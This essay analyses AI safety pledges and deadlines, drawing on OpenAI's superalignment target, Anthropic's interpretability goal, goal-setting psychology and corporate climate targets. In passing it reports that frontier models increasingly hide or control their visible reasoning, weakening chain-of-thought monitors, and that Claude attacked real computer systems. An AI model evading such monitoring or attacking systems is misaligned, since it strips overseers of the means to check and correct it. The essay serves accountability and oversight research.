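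By that test the problem remains unsolved, with about seven months left. On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which states that "alignment is not solved". A year earlier, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he thought most current models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. OpenAI's target is to align future superintelligent models, so good behaviour from today's chatbots doesn't bring the company much closer to it.

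If July 2027 passes without a solution, OpenAI will have missed a goal, but it won't have broken a promise to solve the problem, because it never made one. It did promise effort, including 20% of its computing power, and people can hold it to that. They can also ask what it learned. In the footnote, OpenAI hoped that if it lacked a very high level of confidence in its solutions, its findings would let others "plan appropriately". That comes close to promising a report on failure, but OpenAI stated it only as a hope and set no deadline for it.

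### Amodei's target for interpretability

In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan for models. The two dates are compatible only if detecting most problems is a good deal easier than the full scan, and Amodei didn't explain how much easier.

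Nobody knows how many problems a model has, so nobody can tell directly whether a tool has found most of them. But Amodei described an experiment that could become a test. One team at Anthropic trained a flaw into a model, and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. If Anthropic repeated this with 50 flaws, it could publish a detection rate, although the rate would cover only the kinds of flaw that people think to plant.

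The date is also ambiguous. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins, which is less than four weeks away, or before it ends.

Interpretability has become more useful, but its researchers have also changed their goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), all the company's recent system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, include evidence from interpretability. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, explained that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in serious ways, such as by attacking real computer systems, and the company needs to find out why. Google DeepMind's team had already given up ambitious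 reverse-engineering for more practical work, as Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

Some researchers doubt that the 2027 target is achievable. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post prompted by Amodei's essay, disputes the common argument that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Its author once accepted that argument. On this evidence, Anthropic's target looks unmet in December 2026, but it is hard to be sure without an agreed detection rate.

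### The case against dated promises

Nobody can schedule a discovery, as interpretability research shows. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers found early on that most single neurons, the small computing units inside a model, respond to many unrelated concepts, which blocked progress for a while. Then Anthropic and others realised that an existing technique from signal processing could separate the concepts, and they later identified over 30 million of them in one mid-sized model. During the blockage, a researcher would have had no basis for giving a completion date. Even a date given just after the breakthrough might have been too hopeful, since Amodei thinks a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

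The problem also changes while people work on it. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. The institute then tracked the properties that oversight depends on as it tested new models. By December, Taylor and colleagues had found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

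Much of the difficulty concerns a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Developers often use a second AI system to check this reasoning for signs of trouble. AISI's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning reveals when asked to do so. Anthropic found the same trend in Claude Mythos 5.2, which Lindsey describes as much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

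A safety promise with a deadline needs to specify which models it covers. Suppose a company had promised in 2024 to have reliable monitoring by the end of 2026, and had built an excellent system for reading chains of thought. It might have kept its promise for its 2024 models but failed for the ones it was running at the deadline. A promise that covers only existing models is easier to keep but may protect nobody by the time it falls due, while one that covers whatever the company is running at the deadline commits it to solving a problem it hasn't seen yet.

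The difficulty of predicting research progress doesn't fully excuse a pledge without a deadline, because developers decide how fast to release new models. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warned that capabilities had advanced faster than several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems.

A deadline also gives people a reason to redefine success. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scientific and practical reasons to change direction, and nothing suggests that either did so to meet a date. But a company facing a deadline could make the same kind of change, replacing the goal of understanding a model with that of getting some useful signal from it, and announce that it had finished. The temptation is greater in alignment because success is hard to recognise. According to a 2025 post on Anthropic's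 alignment blog, researchers are unlikely to gain an adequate understanding of alignment in time, and even less likely to know that they have. A company could therefore sincerely believe it had met a target that it had missed.

The Human Genome Project handled this temptation fairly well. It began in 1990 with a 15-year plan and announced that it had finished in April 2003, two years early. Its sequence covered about 92% of the genome, and other scientists didn't publish a complete one until 2022. But the project had a written standard for a "finished" sequence, which left out stretches of DNA that the methods of the time couldn't read, so anyone who thought "finished" was an exaggeration could check what was missing.

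### Safety dates and capability dates

AI companies do set dates for research that makes their models more capable. Chan and colleagues note that Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and the company's target is March 2028. When Altman announced the target in October 2025, he admitted that OpenAI might totally fail to meet it, but thought the public should know about it. OpenAI has since reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it met an earlier goal of building an "automated research intern".

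OpenAI published a date for building an automated researcher, with a warning attached, even though nobody had built one before. Uncertainty alone therefore can't explain why a company gives no date for safety research. Companies have a better argument, which is that safety is hard to measure. As Chan and colleagues point out, a model that seems safer may only have got better at hiding its misbehaviour. This justifies giving a wide range of dates for safety work, or dating only part of it. It doesn't justify giving no date at all, since "automated research intern" is also an imprecise term and OpenAI was willing to decide for itself when it had built one.

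Comparing the two kinds of date can reveal problems that neither reveals alone. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) recounts that the Superalignment team was counting on a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI researcher to solve the rest of the problem, so the July 2027 target depended on a forecast of what AI would be able to do. OpenAI now aims to have its automated AI researcher eight months after that target. An AI that does only alignment research might be easier to build than one that does everything, but it would also have to be trustworthy, which is the hard part. If the two are about equally difficult to build, OpenAI's current timetable would deliver the AI researcher the team was counting on after the date by which it was supposed to have solved the problem.

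Amodei made a similar comparison himself when he wrote that interpretability was in a race with model intelligence. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If the full scan arrives between 2030 and 2035, the gap is three to nine years. Amodei suggested that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years, some of which they could spend on interpretability. Even the whole lead would be shorter than the smallest gap. He could fairly answer that every advance helps and that Anthropic's 2027 goal was meant to provide something useful much sooner. Readers can have this argument with him only because he published the dates.

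Much safety work is closer to engineering than to discovery. Nobody knows when a tool will reliably detect deception, but a company can plan when it will run its best existing tool on every new model. It can schedule building a monitoring system, hiring a testing team or publishing a dataset much as it would schedule a product launch. Even work that a company calls research can sometimes meet a date. In October 2026, Anthropic finished an automated method for finding jailbreaks almost three months early, after warning that progress might be hard to predict.

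### How far forecasts usually miss

People who set dates for their own work tend to set them too early, even when the work is familiar. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), starting with 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses. They asked each student for a realistic completion date, and for the dates they would expect if everything went as well or as badly as possible.

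| Forecast or result | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 |
| Realistic forecast | 33.9 |
| If everything went badly | 48.6 |
| Actual time taken | 55.5 |

Only about 30% of the students finished by their realistic date. On average they took 64% longer than they had predicted, and a week longer than their worst-case estimate. So a company can't correct an optimistic date just by asking its researchers to imagine what might go wrong and allowing extra time for it.

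Later experiments in the paper help explain the error. When students thought aloud while making a forecast, they mostly described their plans for the task and rarely mentioned how long similar tasks had taken them before. In another experiment, students who had to recall their past experience and connect it to the current assignment no longer made forecasts that were too early on average, while students who only recalled the past stayed too optimistic. People were also less optimistic about other people's completion times than about their own.

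The obvious remedy for an AI company is to publish its record on earlier research forecasts beside any new date, and to get an estimate from someone outside the team. But the experiments don't provide a correction factor for the company's date, because students know that a thesis can be finished, while nobody knows whether superintelligence alignment can be achieved. Multiplying OpenAI's four years by the students' overrun, which gives early 2030, therefore doesn't produce a reliable estimate.

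Large projects also have a poor record. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) reports that only 8.5% of the more than 16,000 projects in its database met both their budget and their schedule. Most of these projects involved building things people already knew how to build, so the figure is more relevant to the engineering side of safety work than to discovery, and it suggests that even engineering dates shouldn't be assumed reliable.

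The US National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion experiments in California, was delayed in both construction and research. It was finished in 2009, years behind the original plan. Its scientists then aimed to reach ignition, the point at which a fusion reaction releases more energy than the laser delivers, by the end of September 2012. They succeeded in December 2022, ten years late. An observer in 2013 could have called the programme a failure for missing its deadline, or waited almost another decade to judge it by its result. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows why missing a research date is weak evidence of neglect.

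### Four promises a company can honestly make

A company that doesn't know whether its research will succeed can still promise resources, a decision, a report or a forecast. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier examples, announces in January 2027 that it "will work to detect deception in its models". It could instead make any of these promises.

| What Larkfield promises | Rewritten pledge | What would break it |
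|---|---|---|
| Inputs | "In 2027 and again in 2028, we will use at least 5% of our research compute on detecting deception, counted by our published definition." | Using less than 5% in either year, or counting work outside the definition |
| A decision date | "By 30 June 2028 we will announce whether we will hold back models that fail our deception test." | Making no announcement, or announcing only that the decision needs more time |
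| A report of results | "By 30 September 2028 we will publish how our detector performed on 50 test models, including every miss." | Publishing nothing, or leaving out tests that went badly |
| An outcome with a probability | "We see a 60% chance that by 31 December 2028 our detector will catch planted deception in at least 40 of 50 test models." | Giving a figure that Larkfield doesn't believe, or leaving it up after learning that it is badly wrong |

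The input pledge is the easiest for Larkfield to control. It avoids the main faults of OpenAI's 20% pledge by setting a yearly amount and a way to count it, but Larkfield could keep the pledge for two years and learn nothing.

A decision date suits research that might not work, because it stops a company from leaving the question open forever. Anthropic, for example, promised an internal report on how long it keeps customers' data, and said that within six weeks of finishing the report it would either publish a new safety goal or announce that it wouldn't. It finished the report in March 2026 and announced in May, within the six weeks, that it would set no new goal. Anthropic kept its word, but this kind of promise guarantees only an answer, not a safer model. Larkfield's version would be stronger if Larkfield also had to publish the reasons for its decision.

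A promise to report is most useful when the research fails, since that is when a company would rather keep quiet. Congress similarly instructed the agency responsible for the ignition campaign, before the 2012 deadline, to explain the scientific barriers and give a revised plan if the campaign fell short, and the agency reported that December. Larkfield should choose the 50 test models before it sees any results, or it could drop the ones its detector does poorly on. It may have a good reason to withhold details that would help a model or an attacker evade the detector, but it could still publish the number of misses.

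The forecast is the hardest to hold anyone to. If Larkfield's detector catches only 30 of the 50, the company hasn't broken its word, because it had allowed a 40% chance of falling short. An observer also learns very little from one miss about whether the 60% was honest, but can learn more from a run of forecasts. If Larkfield sets ten separate goals at 60% each, it should expect to meet about six. If the goals are independent, the chance of meeting three or fewer is about 5%, and the chance of meeting one or none is about 1 in 600. In practice a company's goals often fail together, for instance because it moves staff from all of them to a product launch, so observers should ask why it missed several before accusing it of dishonesty.

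A forecast can only be scored if it gives a number. Anthropic attaches phrases such as "moderate confidence" to its goals, which is better than saying nothing, but one reader may take that to mean 50% and another 80%. A forecast also needs a promise of effort alongside it. Otherwise Larkfield could announce a 10% chance of success and do nothing, and its forecast would still look accurate when it failed.

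OpenAI accompanied its four-year target with a pledge of resources and a warning that it might fail, though it didn't say how likely failure was. It could still promise to publish, by July 2027, which of the core challenges it believes it has solved, which it hasn't, and what evidence it would offer to researchers who disagree. It could keep that promise even if the research failed.

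## Specific targets compared with doing one's best: the experimental evidence

A company that could honestly set a target still has to decide whether the target would help. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s by giving some people a specific goal and asking others just to "do your best". Most open-ended safety pledges resemble the second instruction, because the company promises to try without saying how much it will do.

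### Why specific goals usually help

Edwin Locke proposed in 1968 that people do better work with specific, difficult goals than with vague ones. He and Gary Latham developed this into goal-setting theory. *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation* (Seijts, Latham and colleagues, 2004) reports that more than 500 studies have supported the theory.

*Learning versus performance goals* (Seijts and Latham, 2005) explains the effect mainly through motivation. People with a goal concentrate on the work that counts towards it, try harder if the goal is harder, and keep going until they reach it. If they already know the job, they may also look for better ways to do it. At the timber company Weyerhaeuser, truck drivers with a target for daily trips began coordinating by radio so that a truck would always be there when logs were ready. Someone who is only doing their best has no clear marker of progress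 and can decide that almost any result was good enough.

For the theory to apply, people must be committed to the goal, able to reach it and given feedback on their progress. A goal also helps less when the task is complex or when circumstances outside people's control hold them back.

Latham and Baldes (1975), in *The "practical significance" of Locke's theory of goal setting*, tested the theory on 36 logging trucks at six operations in Oklahoma. Drivers told to do their best were loading their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight limit. After they were given a goal of 94%, loads rose above 90% within three months and stayed near that level through the ninth month. The conditions were close to ideal, since the drivers knew how to load a truck and could find out what each load weighed. But the study had no control group of drivers who were still told only to do their best, so some of the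 improvement may have had other causes, such as competition between drivers.

Later researchers pooled many studies in meta-analyses. They measured the effect of a specific goal as the difference between the average results of people with and without one, divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At 0.8, the average person with a specific goal does better than about 79% of the people without one.

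The meta-analyses of the 1980s mostly put the advantage of specific, difficult goals over doing one's best between about 0.4 and 0.8 standard deviations. In 1987 Wood, Mento and Locke combined 125 studies to see whether the effect depended on the complexity of the task. It was about 0.76 for simple tasks such as brainstorming, and about 0.42 for complex ones such as business simulations and scientific and engineering work. So goals still helped with the kind of work that AI safety researchers do, though less than with simple tasks.

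Safety researchers also work in teams. *The effect of goal setting on group performance* (Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends, 2011), a meta-analysis, found that groups with specific, difficult goals performed better than groups with vague ones (an effect size of 0.80). When members who depended on one another each had a goal of maximising their own results, the group did much worse (−1.75, though from only six comparisons), but individual goals of maximising one's contribution to the group had a positive effect. An AI company that turned a research pledge into a quota of papers for each scientist might therefore get less from its team.

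The field evidence closest to an AI laboratory comes from Weyerhaeuser's research and development division. Seijts and Latham report that engineers and scientists who helped set specific, high goals for their performance appraisals improved significantly. Colleagues who got praise, public recognition or money but set no goals did no better than a control group. The goals concerned job performance, so the result doesn't show that a deadline would help anyone make a discovery.

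### Targets on unfamiliar tasks

For research, the theory's most important exception is tasks that people don't yet know how to do. In 1989 Kanfer and Ackerman had beginners direct planes in an air traffic control simulation. Those given a specific, high target did worse than those told to do their best. The usual explanation is that beginners need their full attention to work out how to do a task, and a target makes them think about their score instead.

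Latham and his colleagues then tested learning goals, which ask people to find a certain number of ways to do a task well, against performance goals, which specify a result such as a score or a sales figure. Winters and Latham (1996), in *The Effect of Learning versus Outcome Goals*, gave 114 business students either a simple or a complex scheduling task. On the simple task, students with a performance goal produced more correct schedules than students told to do their best. On the complex task, students with a learning goal beat both other groups. Seijts and Latham (2001), in *The effect of distal learning, outcome, and proximal goals*, repeated the comparison with 96 people who had to learn a scheduling task as they went. People with a learning goal did best, people told to do their best came second, and people with a performance goal did worst.

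In the 2004 experiment by Seijts and colleagues, 170 business students each ran a simulated mobile phone company for 13 "years". Each began with 7% of the market and made decisions about prices, advertising, finance and other matters. After the eighth year the simulated government deregulated the industry, and strategies that had worked before became much less effective. The table gives each group's average market share across three measurements, its share at the end, and how many of its members reached 21%.

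| Instruction | Students | Average share | Final share | Reached 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 59 | 6.7% | 7.5% | 6 |
| Reach a 21% market share | 61 | 6.3% | 6.4% | 1 |
| Find and use six strategies | 50 | 9.3% | 11.1% | 8 |

The students aiming for 21% were the least likely to reach it. Their average share was slightly below that of the students doing their best, but the gap was small enough to be chance, so the target seems to have neither helped nor hurt them. The students with a learning goal bought more market information and spent longer on the simulation, about 102 minutes compared with 91 for those with the 21% target. Their advantage over the 21% group was nearly 0.6 on the scale used in the meta-analyses.

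This experiment resembles safety research more than the logging-truck study does, because methods that work on one generation of AI models can fail on the next. But it doesn't support vague promises, because the students told to "find and use six strategies", a target anyone can check, also did better than those told to do their best.

Short-term goals could make a distant target more effective, because people find out sooner when their approach isn't working, but the evidence is mixed. Latham and Seijts (1999), in *The effects of proximal and distal goals on performance*, paid 39 young adults to make toys, and those with short-term goals as well as a final one earned the most. In the 2001 scheduling experiment, however, adding short-term goals didn't improve performance.

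The group studies also complicate the exception, because Kleingeld and colleagues found no sign that complexity weakened the effect of group goals. The results may differ because complex work isn't always new to the people doing it. Weyerhaeuser's engineers had difficult jobs but knew their trade, whereas the students had never run a phone company. If targets help less when the work is unfamiliar, a target is more likely to help a safety team improve a monitoring system it already operates than invent a method of detecting deception.

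Newer work in sport casts more doubt on the general advantage of specific goals. *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport* (Williamson, Swann and colleagues, 2022) combined 27 studies with 1,764 participants. Non-specific goals had a larger average effect (0.72) than specific ones (0.37), although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Goals about technique had the largest effect (1.36), while goals about winning or ranking had almost none. More than half the participants were novices, and under the theory itself, novices should focus on learning before targets. About half the studies lasted only one session, and people in the comparison groups may have privately set their own goals.

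### The dispute over harmful goals

In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) criticized fellow business school professors for promoting goals too freely. They accepted that specific, challenging goals can raise performance but argued that they cause systematic harm. They wanted managers to treat goal setting like a prescription drug, with a warning label and close supervision.

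One alleged harm is that people neglect whatever the goal leaves out. In an experiment the professors cite, students proofread a paragraph with mistakes in grammar and content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students told to fix only one. In another experiment, people given difficult goals for both quantity and quality sacrificed quality, which is harder to measure. Similarly, an AI company that promised a certain number of safety evaluations could keep its promise by running shallow ones.

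The professors also argue that people stop when they reach a goal, that hard goals encourage risky choices, and that short-term goals crowd out long-term work. They cite research in which companies that issued frequent quarterly earnings reports invested less in research and development.

One of their corporate examples is Sears, which gave its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour in the early 1990s. Staff overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. Another is Ford, which wanted a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and was ready for 1970. Managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, and the resulting car, the Pinto, could catch fire in a collision. These cases show what can go wrong with specific targets, but not how often it does. Many companies set sales quotas without defrauding anyone, and nobody knows how Sears or Ford would have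 behaved with vaguer goals.

A laboratory experiment provides stronger evidence about dishonesty. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) had 154 people make words from sets of seven letters and report their own scores. People who missed a specific goal were more likely to misreport their results than people told only to do their best, even when there was no reward for reaching the goal. This was especially true of those who fell just short. *Motivated to disengage*, a later study of workplace misconduct, treats the hope of a reward as only part of the explanation and examines how commitment to a goal may lead people to excuse their own behaviour.

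Locke and Latham replied the same year in an article whose title asked whether their critics had "abandoned good scholarship". They objected that the critics relied on anecdotes and gave too little weight to hundreds of studies showing benefits. The critics, who had already told Knowledge at Wharton that they were taking "a strong stand", responded with another article.

Both sides of this dispute accept that hard targets can encourage false reporting. Four years before it, Seijts and Latham had written that high performance goals sometimes lead people to distort the truth about whether they have met them. They blamed the type of goal, and recommended learning goals for people who don't yet know how to get the result. The two sides disagree mainly about how common false reporting is and whether better goals would prevent it. Experiments with word puzzles can't show how common it is in large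 organisations, but it does happen there. W. P. Carey News' *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (2016) describes how leaders at the US Veterans Health Administration responded to an ambitious waiting-list goal by creating a fake list that met it.

For AI pledges, the risk of misreporting is greatest when a company measures its own performance and narrowly misses its target. A company that promised 5% of its compute to safety research and used 4.8% could reclassify one project as safety work and announce that it had met the target.

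### What happened to companies' climate targets

In the experiments, a researcher always compares the result with the goal, but companies that set public targets can often avoid that comparison. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*), Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) traced 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020, using reports that companies send each year to CDP, an organisation that collects climate data. They counted a target as having disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it before meeting it or giving a final result.

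| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release on the outcome | Got media coverage of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

Of the companies that reported a final result, 88% succeeded. That figure falls to 61% once the disappearances are included. The researchers probably undercounted disappearances, because they classed a company that met one target and silently dropped another as having met its target. They also left out companies that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether.

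Companies that drop a target haven't always missed it. Jiang and colleagues used emissions data to check the companies that had promised to cut their total emissions by a fixed percentage, and found that about 63% would have missed their targets, while the rest would have met them. Some companies had moved on to more ambitious goals. Finnair's 2020 target vanished from its financial statements, and the airline set new ones for 2025 and 2045, as Columbia News Service reported in *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). A new goal may well be better, but a company that replaces a target just before it falls due avoids reporting whether it met the old one.

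Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. After missing their targets, the companies saw no significant fall in share price, media sentiment or environmental ratings, and no significant rise in shareholder proposals. Media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved after the targets were announced, so a company could benefit from setting a target and expect no penalty for missing it.

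The three companies whose failures were reported in the news, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted them. Around the time of the coverage, FedEx shares did about 4% worse than expected and Kraft Heinz shares about 6% worse. Both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases are too few to show that the coverage caused this. If it did, investors penalized companies for being honest about their failures but not those that hid them.

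Disclosure rules didn't obviously stop targets from disappearing. In countries that required environmental disclosure, 34% of the companies' targets disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find dropping a target less damaging than missing it. But countries with and without such rules also differ in many other ways. Targets disappeared less often in countries with a freer press and among companies whose emissions got more media attention.

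The study can't show whether setting a target led companies to cut emissions, because it compares companies that met their targets with others that also had targets, and companies chose whether to set one. It also relies on the companies' own reports. The pandemic affected emissions in 2020, but only 15% of the disappearances happened that year, so it doesn't explain most of them. Large companies have kept setting targets since. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025.

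### Applying the evidence to AI safety pledges

Most of the experiments tested individuals or small groups for an hour or two, while a safety pledge involves a company with thousands of employees over several years. Kleingeld and colleagues noted a striking lack of recent field studies in organisations. The effect sizes therefore can't predict how much more safety research a company would do if it added a number to its pledge.

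The experiments also gave goals directly to the people doing the work, whereas a company makes its pledge to the public. A company may make a vague pledge but give its safety team precise goals every quarter, or make a precise pledge and never mention it to the team. Critics therefore can't infer weak effort from vague wording alone, and a company can't cite its public target as evidence that its staff are working towards it.

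Commitment is probably the condition that companies are least likely to meet. Students in an experiment usually accept the goal they are given and have no competing work during the session. An AI company has products that need the same people and chips, and the emissions study suggests that it may lose little by dropping a target. AI pledges could turn out differently, since journalists follow a handful of AI companies much more closely than they followed a thousand emissions targets. Fortune reported on OpenAI's 20% pledge within a year of the promise, but that story depended on people inside the company. Outsiders would find it harder to notice when a company quietly drops a pledge.

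The results on complex tasks are easier to apply, because they concern how people learn rather than how companies behave. They support setting a performance target for work a team already knows how to do, and a learning goal for problems nobody has solved. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier examples, wants to replace its promise to "work to detect deception in its models". If it set a target of catching 95% of deceptive answers by December 2028, its researchers would be in the same position as the students who aimed for 21% of the market. The researchers might spend their time adjusting a weak method to score well on a familiar test.

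Larkfield could instead promise to develop and test six different detection methods by that date, and to publish what each one missed. Keeping this promise would be within its control, even if all six methods failed. An observer would still need to check that the methods were really different, because a team one method short in December could split an old one into two.

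## Proposals for milestones, reporting dates and metrics

A company can make an open-ended safety pledge easier to judge by adding whatever the pledge lacks: a test, a report, a date, an amount or an outside judge. Researchers have proposed ways to supply each of these. Companies have also accepted dates in two group agreements with governments, made in Seoul in 2024 and Washington in 2026.

### A test of completion

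After scoring 16 companies on the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The White House never stated how much red-teaming it wanted, for example. They suggested putting such details in an appendix to keep the main text readable.

They also want governments to tailor commitments to each company or to its role in the AI supply chain. The 2023 text included a commitment to protect model weights, even for companies that mostly don't develop models. A 2024 White House agreement on sexual abuse images was better tailored, giving Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms. But a company negotiating its own terms can ask for ones it already meets. Setting terms by role is probably safer, since rivals in the same business would still share a standard.

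### Reports on a schedule

Wang and colleagues also propose that each company publish a report six months after signing, listing what it did for each commitment. The first White House signatories would have reported in January 2024. The report should show whether the company changed its behaviour or only described what it would have done anyway. As a partial model, they cite a web page matching Anthropic's actions to each of its commitments, though they don't treat the page as proof that the company met them.

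Anthropic has since promised to report more regularly. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it gives its overall assessment of the risk from its models and explains why it continues to develop and release them.

Companies can object that detailed reports would reveal secrets, and sometimes they are right, since a full account of how a company protects its model weights would help a thief. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by having an independent reviewer read the full report and check whether the redactions change its conclusions. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic requires this review only when a model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and when the company itself considers the report "significantly redacted". Reviewing every report with substantial cuts would be more useful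 and wouldn't make any more secrets public.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, they also agreed to define when a model's risks would be intolerable, to keep risks below that level, and potentially to stop development if they couldn't.

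At least eight of the 16 signatories had a framework by the Paris summit. Anthropic and OpenAI already had theirs when they signed. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the summit, lists new frameworks from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42, and an updated one from Google DeepMind.

Some of the other eight never published a framework, or took more than a year to do so. Williams and Freund counted only 12 companies with frameworks of this kind in early 2026, about a year after the deadline. Even if all 12 had signed in Seoul, at least four signatories still had nothing comparable.

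The date probably prompted some companies to act, because five published new frameworks around the summit, nine months after making the promise. It also made failure easy to identify, since nobody has to argue about what a reasonable time would have been for a company that had published nothing by March 2025.

The deadline did less to improve quality, since it only required that a document be published. xAI met it with a draft and promised to revise it within three months, but the revision took about six. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave xAI a failing grade for overall safety, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

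The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, but Anthropic acknowledges that it moved away from its implied promise to pause.

This retreat supports the common objection that companies will respond to firmer pledges by promising less, since a company that expects people to check its work has a reason to choose easy terms. Williams and Freund would still rather a company make a modest promise it will keep than an ambitious one it won't, and on balance they support Anthropic's change.

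The objection is strongest for promises that could make a company lose its lead, such as a promise to pause development. It is much weaker for a promise to publish a report by a certain date, because a report takes few resources and doesn't require the company to slow down. Governments could therefore ask for dates on reports and plans even where they can't get firm promises to pause.

### A minimum amount

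Few pledges specify how much a company will spend on safety. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for the safety goals on its public roadmap. They think this would cost relatively little and make the company much more accountable.

Other proposals set a minimum share of computing power. In the LessWrong forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks companies to devote 25% of their compute to safety once models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a larger share after that. The index combines results from many AI benchmarks.

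ptd took the 25% from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital costs at the low end. The choice of 205 points rests on a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from the Chernobyl accident at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the theft scored 169. ptd assumes that every five extra points double the danger, so 36 more points would multiply it by about 150. An attack on that scale would cost roughly $440–880 billion, a range that includes the Chernobyl figure.

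ptd admits that the doubling assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate. The nuclear comparison is weak too, because engineers know what a reactor's safety systems have to do, while nobody knows how much compute it would take to make advanced AI safe. The 25% is better understood as a number that companies might accept. ptd calls it obviously not enough, but hopes it would set a precedent for stronger limits.

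The trigger is a better idea than the 25% figure because an outsider, Epoch AI, calculates ECI scores, whereas Anthropic itself ran the tests that decided when it had reached ASL-3. But outsiders can't easily score a model that a company keeps to itself, so the pledge would have to cover unreleased models as well. It would also have to specify whether the 25% applies to research compute or to all compute, since that choice greatly changed the meaning of Anthropic's 6%.

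Dean and Larsen would instead limit the compute that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In a separate example, they show capabilities research falling from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51%, while research with little effect on capabilities rises only from 4% to 11%. A cap can't replace a minimum for safety research, because a company could obey the cap without doing any more of that research.

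Gan used an economic model to test a possible objection from companies, that they can't promise an amount before they know what the research will need. The developer in the model divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Among the fixed shares Gan tried, committing early left the developer only slightly worse off, unless the safety work also made the models more capable.

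When a company uses the compute also matters. In one version of the model, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if development continues at full speed. Taking compute from customers for safety research, and using more of it early on, cuts this to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%. The starting figures are assumptions, so the results aren't forecasts, but they suggest that a pledge should specify when the company will use the compute. OpenAI's 20% pledge allowed it to leave most of the work until the final year.

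Companies may also inflate the metric by relabelling product research as safety work or by running large experiments that teach them little. Westover and Sheffield observe that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be the simplest protection against relabelling. That would leave a company under a cap no room for safety research. Any more useful definition needs somebody to decide doubtful cases, and the company that made the pledge shouldn't decide them alone.

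### An outside judge

Self-reporting "does not replace the need for external oversight", according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The brief also recommends protecting whistleblowers so that employees can credibly confirm or dispute their employers' claims. Whistleblowers would be especially useful for judging research pledges, because the best evidence about OpenAI's 20% pledge came from people who feared losing their jobs or shares.

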